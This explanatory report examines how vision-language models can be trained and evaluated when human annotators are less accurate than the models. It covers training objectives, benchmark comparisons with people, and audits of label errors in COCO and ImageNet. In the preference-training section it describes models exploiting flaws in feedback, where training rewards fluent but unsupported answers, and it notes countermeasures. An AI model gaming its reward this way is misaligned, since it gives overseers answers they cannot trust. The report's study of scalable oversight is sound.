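# Maintaining superhuman performance in vision-language models when reliable human labels are scarce

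## What is being asked, and where do human labels enter?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and either matches them to each other or answers in text. Developers train and test these models partly on labels from people, such as a caption for a photograph, a diagnosis for a scan, or a vote for the better of two replies. This relies on people judging better than the model. When a model reads images more accurately than its annotators, training on their labels may hold it back or teach it their mistakes, and testing against those labels may not show whether it is still improving.

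On one radiology benchmark, an AI model has outscored trainees but not board-certified radiologists. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested board-certified radiologists, radiology trainees and five AI models on 50 hard diagnostic cases. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45%, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested a new Google model on the same cases. The model scored 51% through the ordinary web interface and averaged 57% over three runs in a setting that allows longer reasoning. The 51% score is a thin lead over the trainees, only three cases in fifty, but all three of the longer runs also beat them.

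If a hospital had paid those trainees, who only took the test, to label scans this difficult, their labels would have been worse than the model's answers by the test's own scoring. Labels from the board-certified radiologists would have been far better than the model's answers, and may remain so. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the best model came close to the radiologists in raw accuracy on a second version of the test with 200 cases, but the radiologists kept a clear lead, 988.7 points to 758, on a score that penalizes confident mistakes.

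A model is superhuman only on a specific task and relative to a specific group of people, when it is more accurate than they are. The choice of group matters a lot. In *ChartMuseum* (2025), a test of chart reading, six people scored 76%, 90%, 92%, 94%, 96% and 96%, so a model at 85% would beat only one of them.

### Two kinds of model

The older kind matches images to captions. Its best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how well an image and a sentence fit. Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, set out how the training works. Take a batch of N images with their N captions, and for each image compute

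exp(cos(image, own caption)/τ) ÷ the sum over all N captions of exp(cos(image, caption)/τ)

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the fraction separates good fits from poor ones. Training pushes the fraction towards 1 for every image, and then does the same with images and captions exchanged. To classify a new picture, a user writes one sentence per category ("a photo of a heron", "a photo of an egret") and takes the category whose sentence fits best. This needs no labelled herons.

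The other kind answers in text and powers today's chatbots. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design: an image encoder, a language model, and a connector that turns the encoder's output into something the language model can process. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, conditioning each token on the image, the question and the answer so far. The two kinds overlap. LLaVA, an early answering model, joined CLIP's image encoder to a language model called Vicuna, so it inherited whatever effects training on web captions had on that encoder.

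### What people supply at each stage

In pretraining, the first stage, CLIP and its relatives learn from image–text pairs that developers collect from the web. Most of the people who wrote the text did not know they were supplying captions for training, but *Position* (2026) counts data of this sort as one of the routes by which human supervision enters supposedly unsupervised learning. A stray wrong caption on a heron photograph does little harm, because thousands of correctly captioned ones outweigh it. But if the error is systematic, with web users habitually writing "egret" under a certain kind of heron, the fraction above rewards the confusion, and more data from the same source entrenches it.

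In supervised fine-tuning people write answers. A training example is an image, an instruction and a target response, and training minimises

−Σ log p(token t of the response | earlier tokens, image, instruction)

which is to say that it makes the written response as probable as it can. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, point out an assumption that usually goes unstated here: the formula treats every token of the response as a perfect target. Where the annotator is wrong and the model would have been right, training lowers the probability of the right answer. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, note that text models do learn to mimic mistakes in demonstrations. A strong model need not sink all the way to its teacher's level, but when Li and colleagues fine-tuned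 CLIP by the usual methods on a weaker model's labels, it ended up close to the weaker model.

Annotators increasingly correct drafts instead of labelling from scratch. In the annotation tool of *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026), an object detector proposes boxes and categories, a vision-language model fills in the descriptions, and a person reviews and corrects the result. Uncertain cases go back for a second human review, and all the models then retrain on the accumulated data. This saves labour, but it also lets a weak annotator harm a strong model, since some corrections will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

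Preference training asks less of people: they compare answers that the model has produced. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then maximises

r(x, y) − β · KL

where r is the predicted reward for answer y to input x, KL measures how far the model has moved from its fine-tuned version, and β sets the price of moving. One collection that *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* covers, MM-RLHF, holds 120,000 such comparisons. Poor labels do more damage here than a poor demonstration does. An annotator who writes a wrong answer passes on that answer. An annotator who cannot tell a true description from a fluent invention creates a standing reward for fluent invention, and the training process goes looking for whatever scores well. Wen and colleagues call this exploiting flaws in feedback. The developers of LLaVA-RLHF met the visual form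 of it, and gave their reward model captions and correct options as extra evidence so that smooth but unsupported answers would count for less.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does without the reward model. An automatic check compares the model's final answer with a gold label, meaning an answer that developers treat as correct, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO, the algorithm that Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, build on, has the model answer the same question several times. Each answer then receives an advantage:

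(its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets six right, but the gold label is wrong and agrees with the two wrong answers. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each right one roughly −0.6. Training then moves the model away from the correct answer, which it gave most of the time. If none of the eight answers matches the faulty label, every reward is zero and equal to the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong gold label therefore does more harm when the model is already prone to the same mistake.

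Finally, people supply the answers that developers use to score the finished model. For CharXiv (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), a test built on 2,323 charts from scientific papers, graduate students chose, adapted or wrote one reasoning question per chart, each with an unambiguous answer, and people checked every answer by hand. Human test-takers scored 80.5% on these questions, and the best model of mid-2024 scored 47.1%. If most of the 19.5 points that people missed come from their own errors rather than errors in the answer key, then a carefully made key can be much more accurate than the people who take the test, and a model could score well above them before errors in the key limited what the test could measure.

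If a tenth of the gold labels in a yes/no test are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, while a model that has learned exactly the annotators' mistakes scores 100%. Training on labels from the same annotators encourages a model to learn those mistakes. Past a certain point, a rising score may therefore reflect only closer agreement with the annotators.

### Three kinds of scarcity

Labels are reliable when their errors are rare and unsystematic enough for the job. Such labels can be scarce because they cost too much, because few experts can give them, or because nobody can. Papers on training without labels often shift between these reasons, but what their experiments are evidence for depends on which reason applies.

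Most of these papers are motivated by the cost of labels. Wei and colleagues call manually annotated data expensive and "an ultimately unsustainable resource". *VisPlay* (2025), which trains a model on signals from its own automated pipeline, is meant for settings where annotations are "costly, limited, or unavailable". Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, add that human preference labels go out of date as models improve, but this too is a matter of cost, since someone could be paid to collect fresh ones. Accordingly, Wei and colleagues simulated missing labels by hiding the answers in standard training sets. This is a sensible way to measure how much annotation a method can save, but it is weak evidence about tasks for which no one could have written the answers.

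Expertise is harder to buy. Board-certified radiologists scored 38 percentage points higher than trainees on the radiology test, but a trainee's label looks just like a specialist's once it is in a data set. Good labels do exist, but a developer who needs them has to find the right people and wait for them.

Huang and colleagues say the superhuman problem arises when either of two conditions holds. Either the task has become so complex that even experts cannot annotate it reliably, or the model has become so much better than the experts that they can neither find the flaws in its answer nor tell which of two answers is better. Spending more on labels does not help in either case. When labels are merely expensive, a developer can test a cheaper substitute by paying for a few hundred good labels and checking whether the substitute agrees with them. That check is impossible when nobody can give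 good labels.

Reliable labels can exist even when people cannot produce them from the input alone. In a text experiment by Wen and colleagues, the task was to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators reached an estimated 60% accuracy, while a language model trained on labels it had generated itself reached 80%, which is superhuman by ordinary standards. Reliable labels were still available because the bloggers had stated their own gender. Some image tasks also have records that supply the correct label.

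### Two things to maintain

"Maintaining performance" can mean keeping a model accurate on questions that have a correct answer, such as whether the appendix in a scan is inflamed. On these questions, the model can be right even when every annotator is wrong. It can also mean keeping a model faithful to what people want. Here people set the standard, so a model cannot be more correct than people in general about what they want in the way that it can be about an appendix. An individual annotator may still misreport a wish, or want something only because of a false belief about the image.

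Wen and colleagues ran a small test of their method for drawing out what a model already knows without giving it labels. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and assembled pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the word "sun" always counted as better. Using the method, a model did no better than guessing at which poem was better. This was to be expected, because the preference belonged to one imaginary reader and could not be inferred from knowledge of poetry. The same method had matched training on gold labels when the task was to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct.

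In practice, a single label often combines a judgment of correctness with a preference. Annotators who compare two answers about an image weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety and faithfulness to the image, then return one verdict. If a model has outgrown its annotators on correctness, a developer would like to discard that part of the verdict and keep the part about helpfulness, but can't separate them when the verdict is only "A is better than B". Evidence that a model can do without human labels on geometry problems therefore doesn't show that it can do without human preferences. Nor does evidence that those preferences remain indispensable justify relying on people's diagnoses.

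### How the concern reached images

The worry that supervisors cannot keep up is older than these models. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues gave the name "scalable oversight" to the problem of training a system when the real measure of its success is too expensive to apply often. Later work shifted the emphasis from expense to the supervisor's competence. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that two models debate an answer before a weaker judge, and in 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable language model.

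OpenAI introduced the term "superalignment" in 2023 for the task of aligning systems more capable than the people who supervise them. That same year, its researchers ran the first weak-to-strong experiments, in which a small language model supervised a much larger one. Huang and colleagues later restated the task as learning from noisy labels at scale when the model is stronger than the experts. They wrote about text models but noted in a footnote that many of their claims would also apply to multimodal models.

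*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) explicitly raises the prospect that vision-language models' capabilities "may surpass human evaluators", and Li and colleagues make the same case for CLIP. Both studies had to simulate this situation, and both used a model rather than a person as the supervisor. Adhikari and Lapata's judge is a language model that cannot see the picture, and Li and colleagues' supervisor is a weaker vision model.

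## Do vision-language models outperform people?

Vision-language models outperform people on some tasks but not others. The best models now beat college seniors at exam questions with pictures, so researchers don't need to simulate a supervisor who is worse than the model on such tasks. But in January 2026, the best model that researchers tried on a set of simple visual puzzles did worse than six-year-olds. The premise that models outperform their annotators therefore needs checking for each task, and many of the available scores are less comparable than they look.

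### Exam questions with pictures

The best case for superhuman performance comes from MMMU, a collection of about 11,500 college-level questions with images in 30 subjects, from art to engineering. Its developers tested 90 college seniors, three per subject, who could consult their textbooks. The weakest performers scored 76.2% and the strongest 88.6%. On 1 September 2026, *MMMU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard from the evaluation company Vals AI, listed six models above 88.6%, led by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 90.64%.

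These scores are not quite comparable, because the people and the models took different tests. The seniors answered questions from the original MMMU, while the models answered about 1,700 questions from MMMU-Pro, a later revision. Vals AI puts the standard deviation of its scores at about one percentage point, so Claude Fable 5.1's lead of two points over the best seniors is modest, and the sixth model's lead of a quarter of a point is not meaningful. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison, citing a score of 92.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU itself. That is four points above the best seniors, which makes the claim fairly safe.

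This comparison is only with college seniors. If a developer hired such students to write gold labels for these questions, their answers would now be slightly worse, on average, than the model's. The comparison does not show how thirty professors would have scored.

A model can also score high on MMMU without reading images well. *MMStar*, an earlier study cited by Chen and colleagues, found that models could score 42.9% on MMMU without any images, where random guessing among four options would give 25%. The wording of some questions reveals the answer, and others need only subject knowledge. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions from the text alone and reads the image correctly in five out of six of the rest. It scores 90%, even though it misreads one in six of the images it needs. People gain from such questions too, but probably less than models do, since no college senior has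 read as widely as a model trained on much of the web.

Answering from knowledge rather than from the picture does not undermine the MMMU result for labelling purposes, because the label is just as correct either way. But the result does not carry over to tasks where the answer lies only in the picture.

### Describing scenes and reading relationships

Models now roughly match people on two other tasks. One is describing what is happening in an image. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, tested nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images. Half were everyday photographs from a standard data set, and half were film stills of complicated social situations. Twenty crowd workers described each image, and fifty others voted for the best description, which became the gold standard. The researchers then embedded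 all the other descriptions and measured their cosine similarity to the gold standard.

On the film stills, the four older captioning models did worse than even the four human descriptions with the fewest votes. The five newer models, up to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the human descriptions ranked second to fifth. The newer models did about as well on 100 other images that had never been online, so memorisation of the film stills does not explain their performance.

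However, this design could not have shown more than "close to the best people", because the gold standard is a sentence that one person wrote. A model that mentioned something important which that person had missed would score lower for it. The study's error counts have the same limit, because an object counted as relevant only if the human description mentioned it. The study therefore measures agreement with good crowd workers more than accuracy about the world. It does suggest that a caption from one randomly chosen worker is no longer better than the model's own.

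The other task, from *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), is to judge whether two people had met before, and it has a recorded answer. The 20-second clips come from conversations between 96 pairs of people, half of which already knew each other. Every pair was playing the same ice-breaker game, so the topic didn't reveal which pairs had met. In the video condition, which included sound, 92 US residents each judged 32 clips.

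The average person was right 60.9% of the time. The best of five video models, a version of Google's Gemini, scored 66.7%, while the other four scored between 53% and 58%, below the average person. A majority vote of everyone who had watched a clip, usually about thirty people, scored 71.9%, and only one of the 92 raters beat it. With only 96 pairs, the 95% interval around Gemini's score runs from 57% to 75%, so its lead over the average person and its shortfall against the majority vote could both be due to chance. Gemini was also picked as the best model using these same clips, which tends to inflate its score.

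The model's score also doesn't seem to depend on the visual input, since another Gemini model reached the same 66.7% from the sound alone. People scored about 4.5 points higher with the picture than without it.

The model's errors also differ from the crowd's. It recognised 44 of the 48 pairs of strangers but only 20 of the 48 acquainted pairs, so 28 of its 32 mistakes went in the same direction. The crowd was about equally good at both. Signal detection theory separates how well a rater tells two classes apart from how readily the rater gives one of the answers. The first quantity is

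d′ = z(share of acquainted pairs called familiar) − z(share of strangers called familiar)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The model's d′ was 1.12 and the crowd's 1.16, which is nearly the same. On a balanced set, a rater with a d′ of 1.12 and no leaning either way would score about 71%. The model could thus catch up with the crowd just by requiring less evidence before it answers "familiar".

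Without that correction, the model would be a poor annotator. It would label more than half of the acquainted pairs as strangers, and asking it again would not fix these errors because they come from a consistent bias. Two labellers with similar accuracy can therefore produce very different training data.

### Counting, tracing and comparing

People remain far ahead on tasks that need close looking and almost no knowledge. Chen and colleagues assembled 388 questions based on types of puzzle found in children's textbooks and developmental tests. Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three runs, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Four groups of 20 children, aged three, six, ten and twelve, also took a shorter test of 20 questions. On that test, Gemini scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds,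 and most of the other models scored well below the three-year-olds. The children all came from one school and their test was short, but the adults' lead over the models on the full test is too large for these limitations to matter.

The gap varies a lot by task. These are some of the puzzles, with the adults' average and the score of whichever model did best on each:

| Task | Adults | Best model |
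|---|---|---|
| Counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden | 100% | 20.5% |
| Finding the identical figure among similar ones | 80% | 26.5% |
| Solving a maze | 95% | 30% |
| Completing a 3D pattern | 100% | 47.2% |
| Continuing a pattern of rotations | 100% | 70% |
| Following curves through crossings | 100% | 83.3% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the models turn the image into something like a verbal description and then reason about the description. This would explain why the models do comparatively well on rotations, since a rule such as "a quarter turn each time" is easy to put into words and the exact outline of an irregular shape is not. The researchers inferred this from the models' written reasoning and did not test it directly.

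*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a benchmark of 17 tasks in which no short description of the picture contains the answer, such as counting tangled loops of rope or listing the labels along a winding path. A program generates each puzzle and its answer, and an image model then redraws the puzzle as a realistic photograph. Three people each answered all 85 questions and scored 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%. The best model, GPT-5.5, got nine right, or 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which scores 89.31% on MMMU-Pro, got three right.

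The redrawing is a possible weakness, because an image model could add or remove a loop without anyone noticing. But if this had happened often, three people would be very unlikely to have agreed with the original answers 96% of the time. The wording of the questions doesn't help either, since GPT-5.5 got two questions right (2.4%) without the image. It got the same score with the image but no reasoning beforehand.

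On counting tasks, the models counted too few items, and they missed a larger share when there were more to count. When asked which panels differed between two pictures, some answered "none" almost every time. When asked to follow a path, they usually lost it within the first step or two. Several models from different companies made these same mistakes, so pooling their answers is less likely to produce reliable labels.

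The models did better when they could write and run their own image-analysis code. Claude Fable 5 solved 43 of the 85 questions this way. But it took about 14 minutes and $7.63 of computing per question, and it often failed to detect errors in its code, such as treating a shadowed hedge in a maze as an open corridor. People took about 34 seconds. At the $10 to $12 an hour that Girard and colleagues paid their raters, a human answer would cost about ten cents and would be nearly twice as likely to be right.

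None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested it and seven other models on 2,876 short questions about images. GPT-6 Astra came first with 65.6%. It solved 84% of the line-tracing questions, against 28% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the older results on tracing may be out of date. It solved only 27.5% of the counting questions, and no other model did better.

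Even these figures rely on lenient scoring, which counted a question as solved if any of three attempts was right. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from about 22%, if it got each solved question right only once, to close to 65.6%, if it answers consistently. A developer who wanted to use the model as an annotator would need to know its single-attempt accuracy.

Knowing what an image normally contains helps models on most questions, but it can also make them misread what is there. In one of the failures, a speech bubble in a picture contained the letters "cirto". GPT-6 Astra read them as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three attempts, and three other models made the same mistake.

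### Tests that people cannot lose

Su and colleagues give no overall human score, and one would not be informative. They accepted a question only if three adults, working separately and with a limit of 60 seconds, all gave the verified answer, so any human score on the accepted questions would be close to 100%. They then removed questions that were already easy for models.

To illustrate what these filters do, suppose people and a model each answer 800 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, so they tie on the full set. If their errors are independent, 640 questions are answered correctly by both, 160 only by people, 160 only by the model, and 40 by neither.

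Suppose we now keep only the questions that people can solve. People score 100% on the 800 that remain, and the model scores 80%. If we then remove half of the 640 questions that the model also solves, as too easy to be informative, 480 remain. People still score 100% on these, and the model's score falls to 67% only because the set of questions has changed.

Su and colleagues wanted to find out what models cannot yet do, and the filters are sensible for that purpose. They say their scores do not estimate how often models go wrong in everyday use, and they do not report how many questions the last step removed. But the first filter deletes the 160 questions that only the model could answer, which are the questions on which human labels would hold a model back. A benchmark made this way can show that people are still better at something, but it cannot show that a model has overtaken them.

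The other two perception tests are less exposed to this. The sixteen adults who took Chen and colleagues' test missed about 6% of the questions, so their score is a real measurement. However, the researchers had discarded any question on which reviewers could not agree, and had looked for tasks that young children can do. Zhang and colleagues used a program instead of people to supply the answers, but they chose types of task to expose a weakness they suspected models had. The 85-point gap is therefore good evidence about counting loops and tracing paths, but poor evidence about how a model compares with people on an average photograph.

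A model can also do well on unfamiliar visual problems and still fail at simple visual tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a set of interactive puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the foundation as saying that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% from a run on its own software, which changes two settings to match real-world use more closely. The games need no human labels because they automatically record whether the player has finished a level. The same model still gets nearly three quarters of Su and colleagues' counting questions wrong.

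### Which labels have models outgrown?

A developer cannot tell from a model's overall rank whether it outperforms people. Even within the same family, a higher-ranked model can do worse on a given task. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared larger and smaller versions of 19 openly available models on standard benchmarks. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, the larger model was clearly worse on some category of question. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters scored 84% on jigsaw-style puzzles, while one with 30 billion scored 60%.

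Many of these 375 cases could be due to chance, since only 133 pass the usual significance test, even before correcting for the number of tests. But 13 categories showed the same reversal in at least three of the four model families, which is unlikely to be chance. A developer who assumes that a newer, larger model outperforms the annotators on every task may be wrong about some tasks on which its predecessor did better.

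The scarcity argument applies best when questions are hard because they require knowledge and the annotators are students or trainees. Examples include college-level questions and the difficult scans that Gemini 3 Pro read better than radiology trainees. In both cases, though, better-qualified people may be able to supply better labels. Board-certified radiologists still read those scans far better than the model did, and none of the comparisons here shows a model beating the leading specialists at reading images. The comparisons show a shortage of expert labels, but the stronger claim that nobody can supply good labels any more still depends on how models are expected to improve.

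For scene descriptions and social judgments, a single crowd worker's label probably adds little to what the model can already do, but pooling several workers' labels still helps. In Girard and colleagues' video test, the majority vote was 11 points more accurate than the average rater and was not biased towards either answer. If a developer buys one label per image and the model does better, this shows only that one label is not enough.

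People are still much better annotators than vision-language models for counting, tracing and fine comparison, and they are often cheaper. Any shortage of labels for these tasks is due to limited budgets. Training a model on its own answers instead of human labels would teach it to keep undercounting.

Many real labels require both finding something and naming it. A radiologist has to find a nodule before naming it, and people also miss things. Zhang and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which readers had never looked directly at about 30% of the nodules they missed on chest X-rays. A model may well be able to name more diagnoses than the trainee who marks the scan but still be worse at counting the spots, so it makes sense to test finding and naming separately when a label combines them.

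## When are human labels of images unreliable?

Human labels of images are least reliable where annotators make the same mistakes. If one annotator overlooks a person in a photograph, a second will often notice, but annotators who can't tell two snake species apart may all choose the wrong one, and the error then can't be detected from their labels.

COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with object labels, contains several kinds of error. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabelled 500 of its images. The original annotators missed people in the background or behind glass, mostly through random slips. They were inconsistent about whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear", which is ambiguous until someone defines the category. They also labelled a scooter as a "motorcycle" and a mouse and keyboard as a "laptop". Most of the objects they wrongly marked as present were mix-ups with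 something similar or related, so these errors look systematic, meaning other annotators would probably make them too.

Labels can be wrong because annotators lack expertise. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that has been a standard test since 2012, one photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a different species that looks almost identical to a layperson. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026). Such errors tend to be systematic because the resemblance fools almost everyone without training.

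The remedy depends on the cause:

| Cause | Example | More annotators | Clearer instructions | Better experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Missing a person behind glass | Help a lot | Help a little | Help a little |
| Ambiguous category | Is a teddy bear a bear? | Only reveal the split | Help a lot | Don't help |
| Ambiguous image | Is the liquid water or oil? | Only reveal the split | Help if "can't tell" is allowed | Rarely help |
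| Missing expertise | Viper or sidewinder? | Don't help | Help a little | Help a lot |
| Other systematic error | Scooter labelled as motorcycle | Don't help | Help once someone has noticed | Sometimes help |

### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose three annotators each get 5% of yes/no questions wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens at the rate

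3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7% of the time. Paying for three labels instead of one removes six errors out of seven.

If the three annotators all make the same mistakes, however, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time, and the second and third labels add nothing. Real annotators probably share some mistakes but not all. Suppose every annotator gets the same 1% of questions wrong, and the rest of their errors are independent. A majority of three is then wrong about 1.5% of the time, and adding more annotators cannot bring this below 1%.

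Volkov and colleagues also point out that taking the majority vote of crowd workers reduces random errors but leaves their shared biases in place. They cite an earlier finding that, for fine-grained categories, one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels. A developer who needs images of snakes labeled should therefore hire a herpetologist rather than crowd workers.

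### What clearer instructions can fix

The best measurement of how instructions affect agreement between annotators comes from *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test for models that judge other models' answers about images. Three people assessed each long answer. In pilot rounds, all three agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. Some annotators were objecting to details they couldn't determine from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told them to concentrate on major errors and omissions, and unanimous agreement rose to 75%. When annotators compared two answers, the share of cases without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

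We can estimate accuracy from these agreement rates if we assume that every question has a right answer and that each annotator errs independently at the rate p. All three annotators then agree at the rate 1 − 3p(1 − p). The 61% agreement before the change would correspond to an error rate of about 15% per annotator, and the 75% after it to about 9%. A majority vote would be wrong about 6% of the time before the change and about 2% after it.

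These estimates are probably too optimistic, because annotators who share a misconception also agree with each other. Part of the improvement also came from new instructions that told annotators to ignore some of the points they had disagreed about. Making the question easier in this way is reasonable, but it doesn't mean the annotators became better at seeing. A quarter of the judgments still weren't unanimous, even with expert annotators paid $250 an hour.

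Reviewers can also differ in how strict they are. In *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models*, Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues (2026) asked two reviewers per language to check captions that a single model had written in five languages. The reviewers accepted the content of 96.4% of the Italian captions but only 79.2% of the French ones. The two French reviewers also agreed with each other less than the Italian reviewers did (chance-corrected agreement of 0.68 versus 0.98). Across the languages, reviewers tended to disagree about things like whether an object was white or grey, or how much plausible but unverifiable detail to accept. Some of the gap between French and Italian may therefore come from the reviewers rather than the captions.

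When the image itself is unclear, a data set can record the uncertainty instead of a single answer. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) does this with soft labels, which divide the weight among several answers. For example, one object in COCO gets 0.73 for "can't solve", 0.19 for "cup" and 0.07 for "bottle", so a model that answers "cup" is only partly correct.

People can also disagree about preferences without anyone making an error. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) asked 115 people which of two pairs of pictures or words was more alike, and treated disagreement as real diversity in how people understand meaning. Extra annotators still help by measuring the split more precisely, but a majority vote discards the minority's view. Majority voting can therefore make a model less faithful to what people want, even though it can make diagnoses more accurate.

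### What audits have found

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) was the first broad audit. The researchers used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, then showed flagged examples to crowd workers, five per example. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. By this standard, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% were wrong in ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 images used for testing. These are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had not flagged. The researchers concluded that most of the errors were systematic.

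Volkov and colleagues reviewed the whole validation set with seven trained annotators and put the error rate at about 12%. They also found that 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one category and that 3.8% show nothing from any of them. Much of this comes from how the images were collected, not from people misperceiving them. The original label usually came from the search query that had retrieved the image, so often no single category fit the image well.

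Trained annotators make mistakes too. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, an earlier paper by the same group (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), describes how annotators rechecked difficult images where OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with the group's own new labels. The annotators adopted the model's label or added it to theirs in about half of these cases, and kept their own in the rest. The model was therefore not a safe replacement for them either.

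Tests built on older labels inherit the errors. POPE, a popular test of whether models imagine objects that aren't there, asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and takes its answers from COCO. Neuhaus and Hein had two people agree on a new answer to each question:

| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Newer tests have problems too. Human auditors found errors in 12.9% of 2,800 multiple-choice questions in *SAFIRE* (2026), a test about fire and smoke. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) examines MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 8.9% of them, all the readable answers from three models were the same option, which differed from the gold label. These questions are only candidates for correction, because models also share mistakes. When two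 of the three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time.

A gold label can also be correct but incomplete. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that 28–48% of the answers marked wrong in ST-VQA, a test with short written answers, were acceptable in meaning. Giving credit for them raises models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. The scoring rule is at fault because it accepts too few ways of phrasing the answer.

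Baiamonte and colleagues found that a model can correct errors in some human annotations. They gave Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, a set of photographs with their original descriptions and had it write new captions. One original description gave the logo on a worker's shirt as "Haussmann Supple". The new caption correctly gives it as "HOSMER SUPPLY".

The annotator may well have read the shirt correctly, because people spoke the original descriptions aloud and software transcribed them. This weakens the example as evidence against human annotators. The researchers also don't report how many errors the model fixed. The example does show that a model can catch a mistake in a human label when the image clearly shows the right answer, but the same model got about 40% of counting answers wrong, and people had to correct those by hand.

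### How wrong labels distort scores

Take a yes/no test in which a fraction e of the labels is wrong, and a model with a true accuracy of a. If the model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, the model agrees with the labels at the rate

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A model's score counts questions where the model and the human label are both right and questions where both are wrong. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that is 95% accurate scores 90.5%, and a perfect model scores 95%.

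Label errors are fairly harmless for comparing models if they are independent of the models' own errors. When a fraction e of the labels is wrong, each point of real improvement raises the score by 1 − 2e points, or 0.9 points at a 5% error rate, so the better model still scores higher on a large enough test. Comparisons become unreliable when a model makes the same mistakes as the annotators. A model that copies every wrong label and makes no other mistakes is 95% accurate but scores 100%.

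A more general version works for any number of answer options. Let c be the share of wrong labels that the model reproduces, and k the share of those questions that it answers correctly. Then

score − true accuracy = e(c − k)

The score is too high if the model repeats wrong labels more often than it gives the correct answer for those images, and too low if it repeats them less often.

Kisel and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate both quantities. They relabelled 31,250 ImageNet images, and on 2,972 of these the original label was wrong although another category was right. The following estimates for three models come from combining the study's accuracy figures:

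| Model | Reproduces the wrong label | Gives a correct label | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 61% | 28% | +3.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 38% | None |
| InternVL3.5 | 29% | 40% | −1.0 point |

EVA-02 is an image classifier that learned from ImageNet's own training labels, and the other two are general vision-language models. A model can match a wrong label without having copied the error, since wrong labels often fall on confusing images, and GPT-4o matched more than a third of them. But EVA-02 matched them far more often.

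With the corrected labels, EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 13.7 points to 7.7. Part of the drop comes from more lenient scoring, which accepts any valid label for an image with several objects and any answer for an image with no valid category. But EVA-02's own score falls by 0.1 points even though it benefits from the same leniency. The old labels therefore exaggerated EVA-02's lead, though it remains the most accurate of the 13 models.

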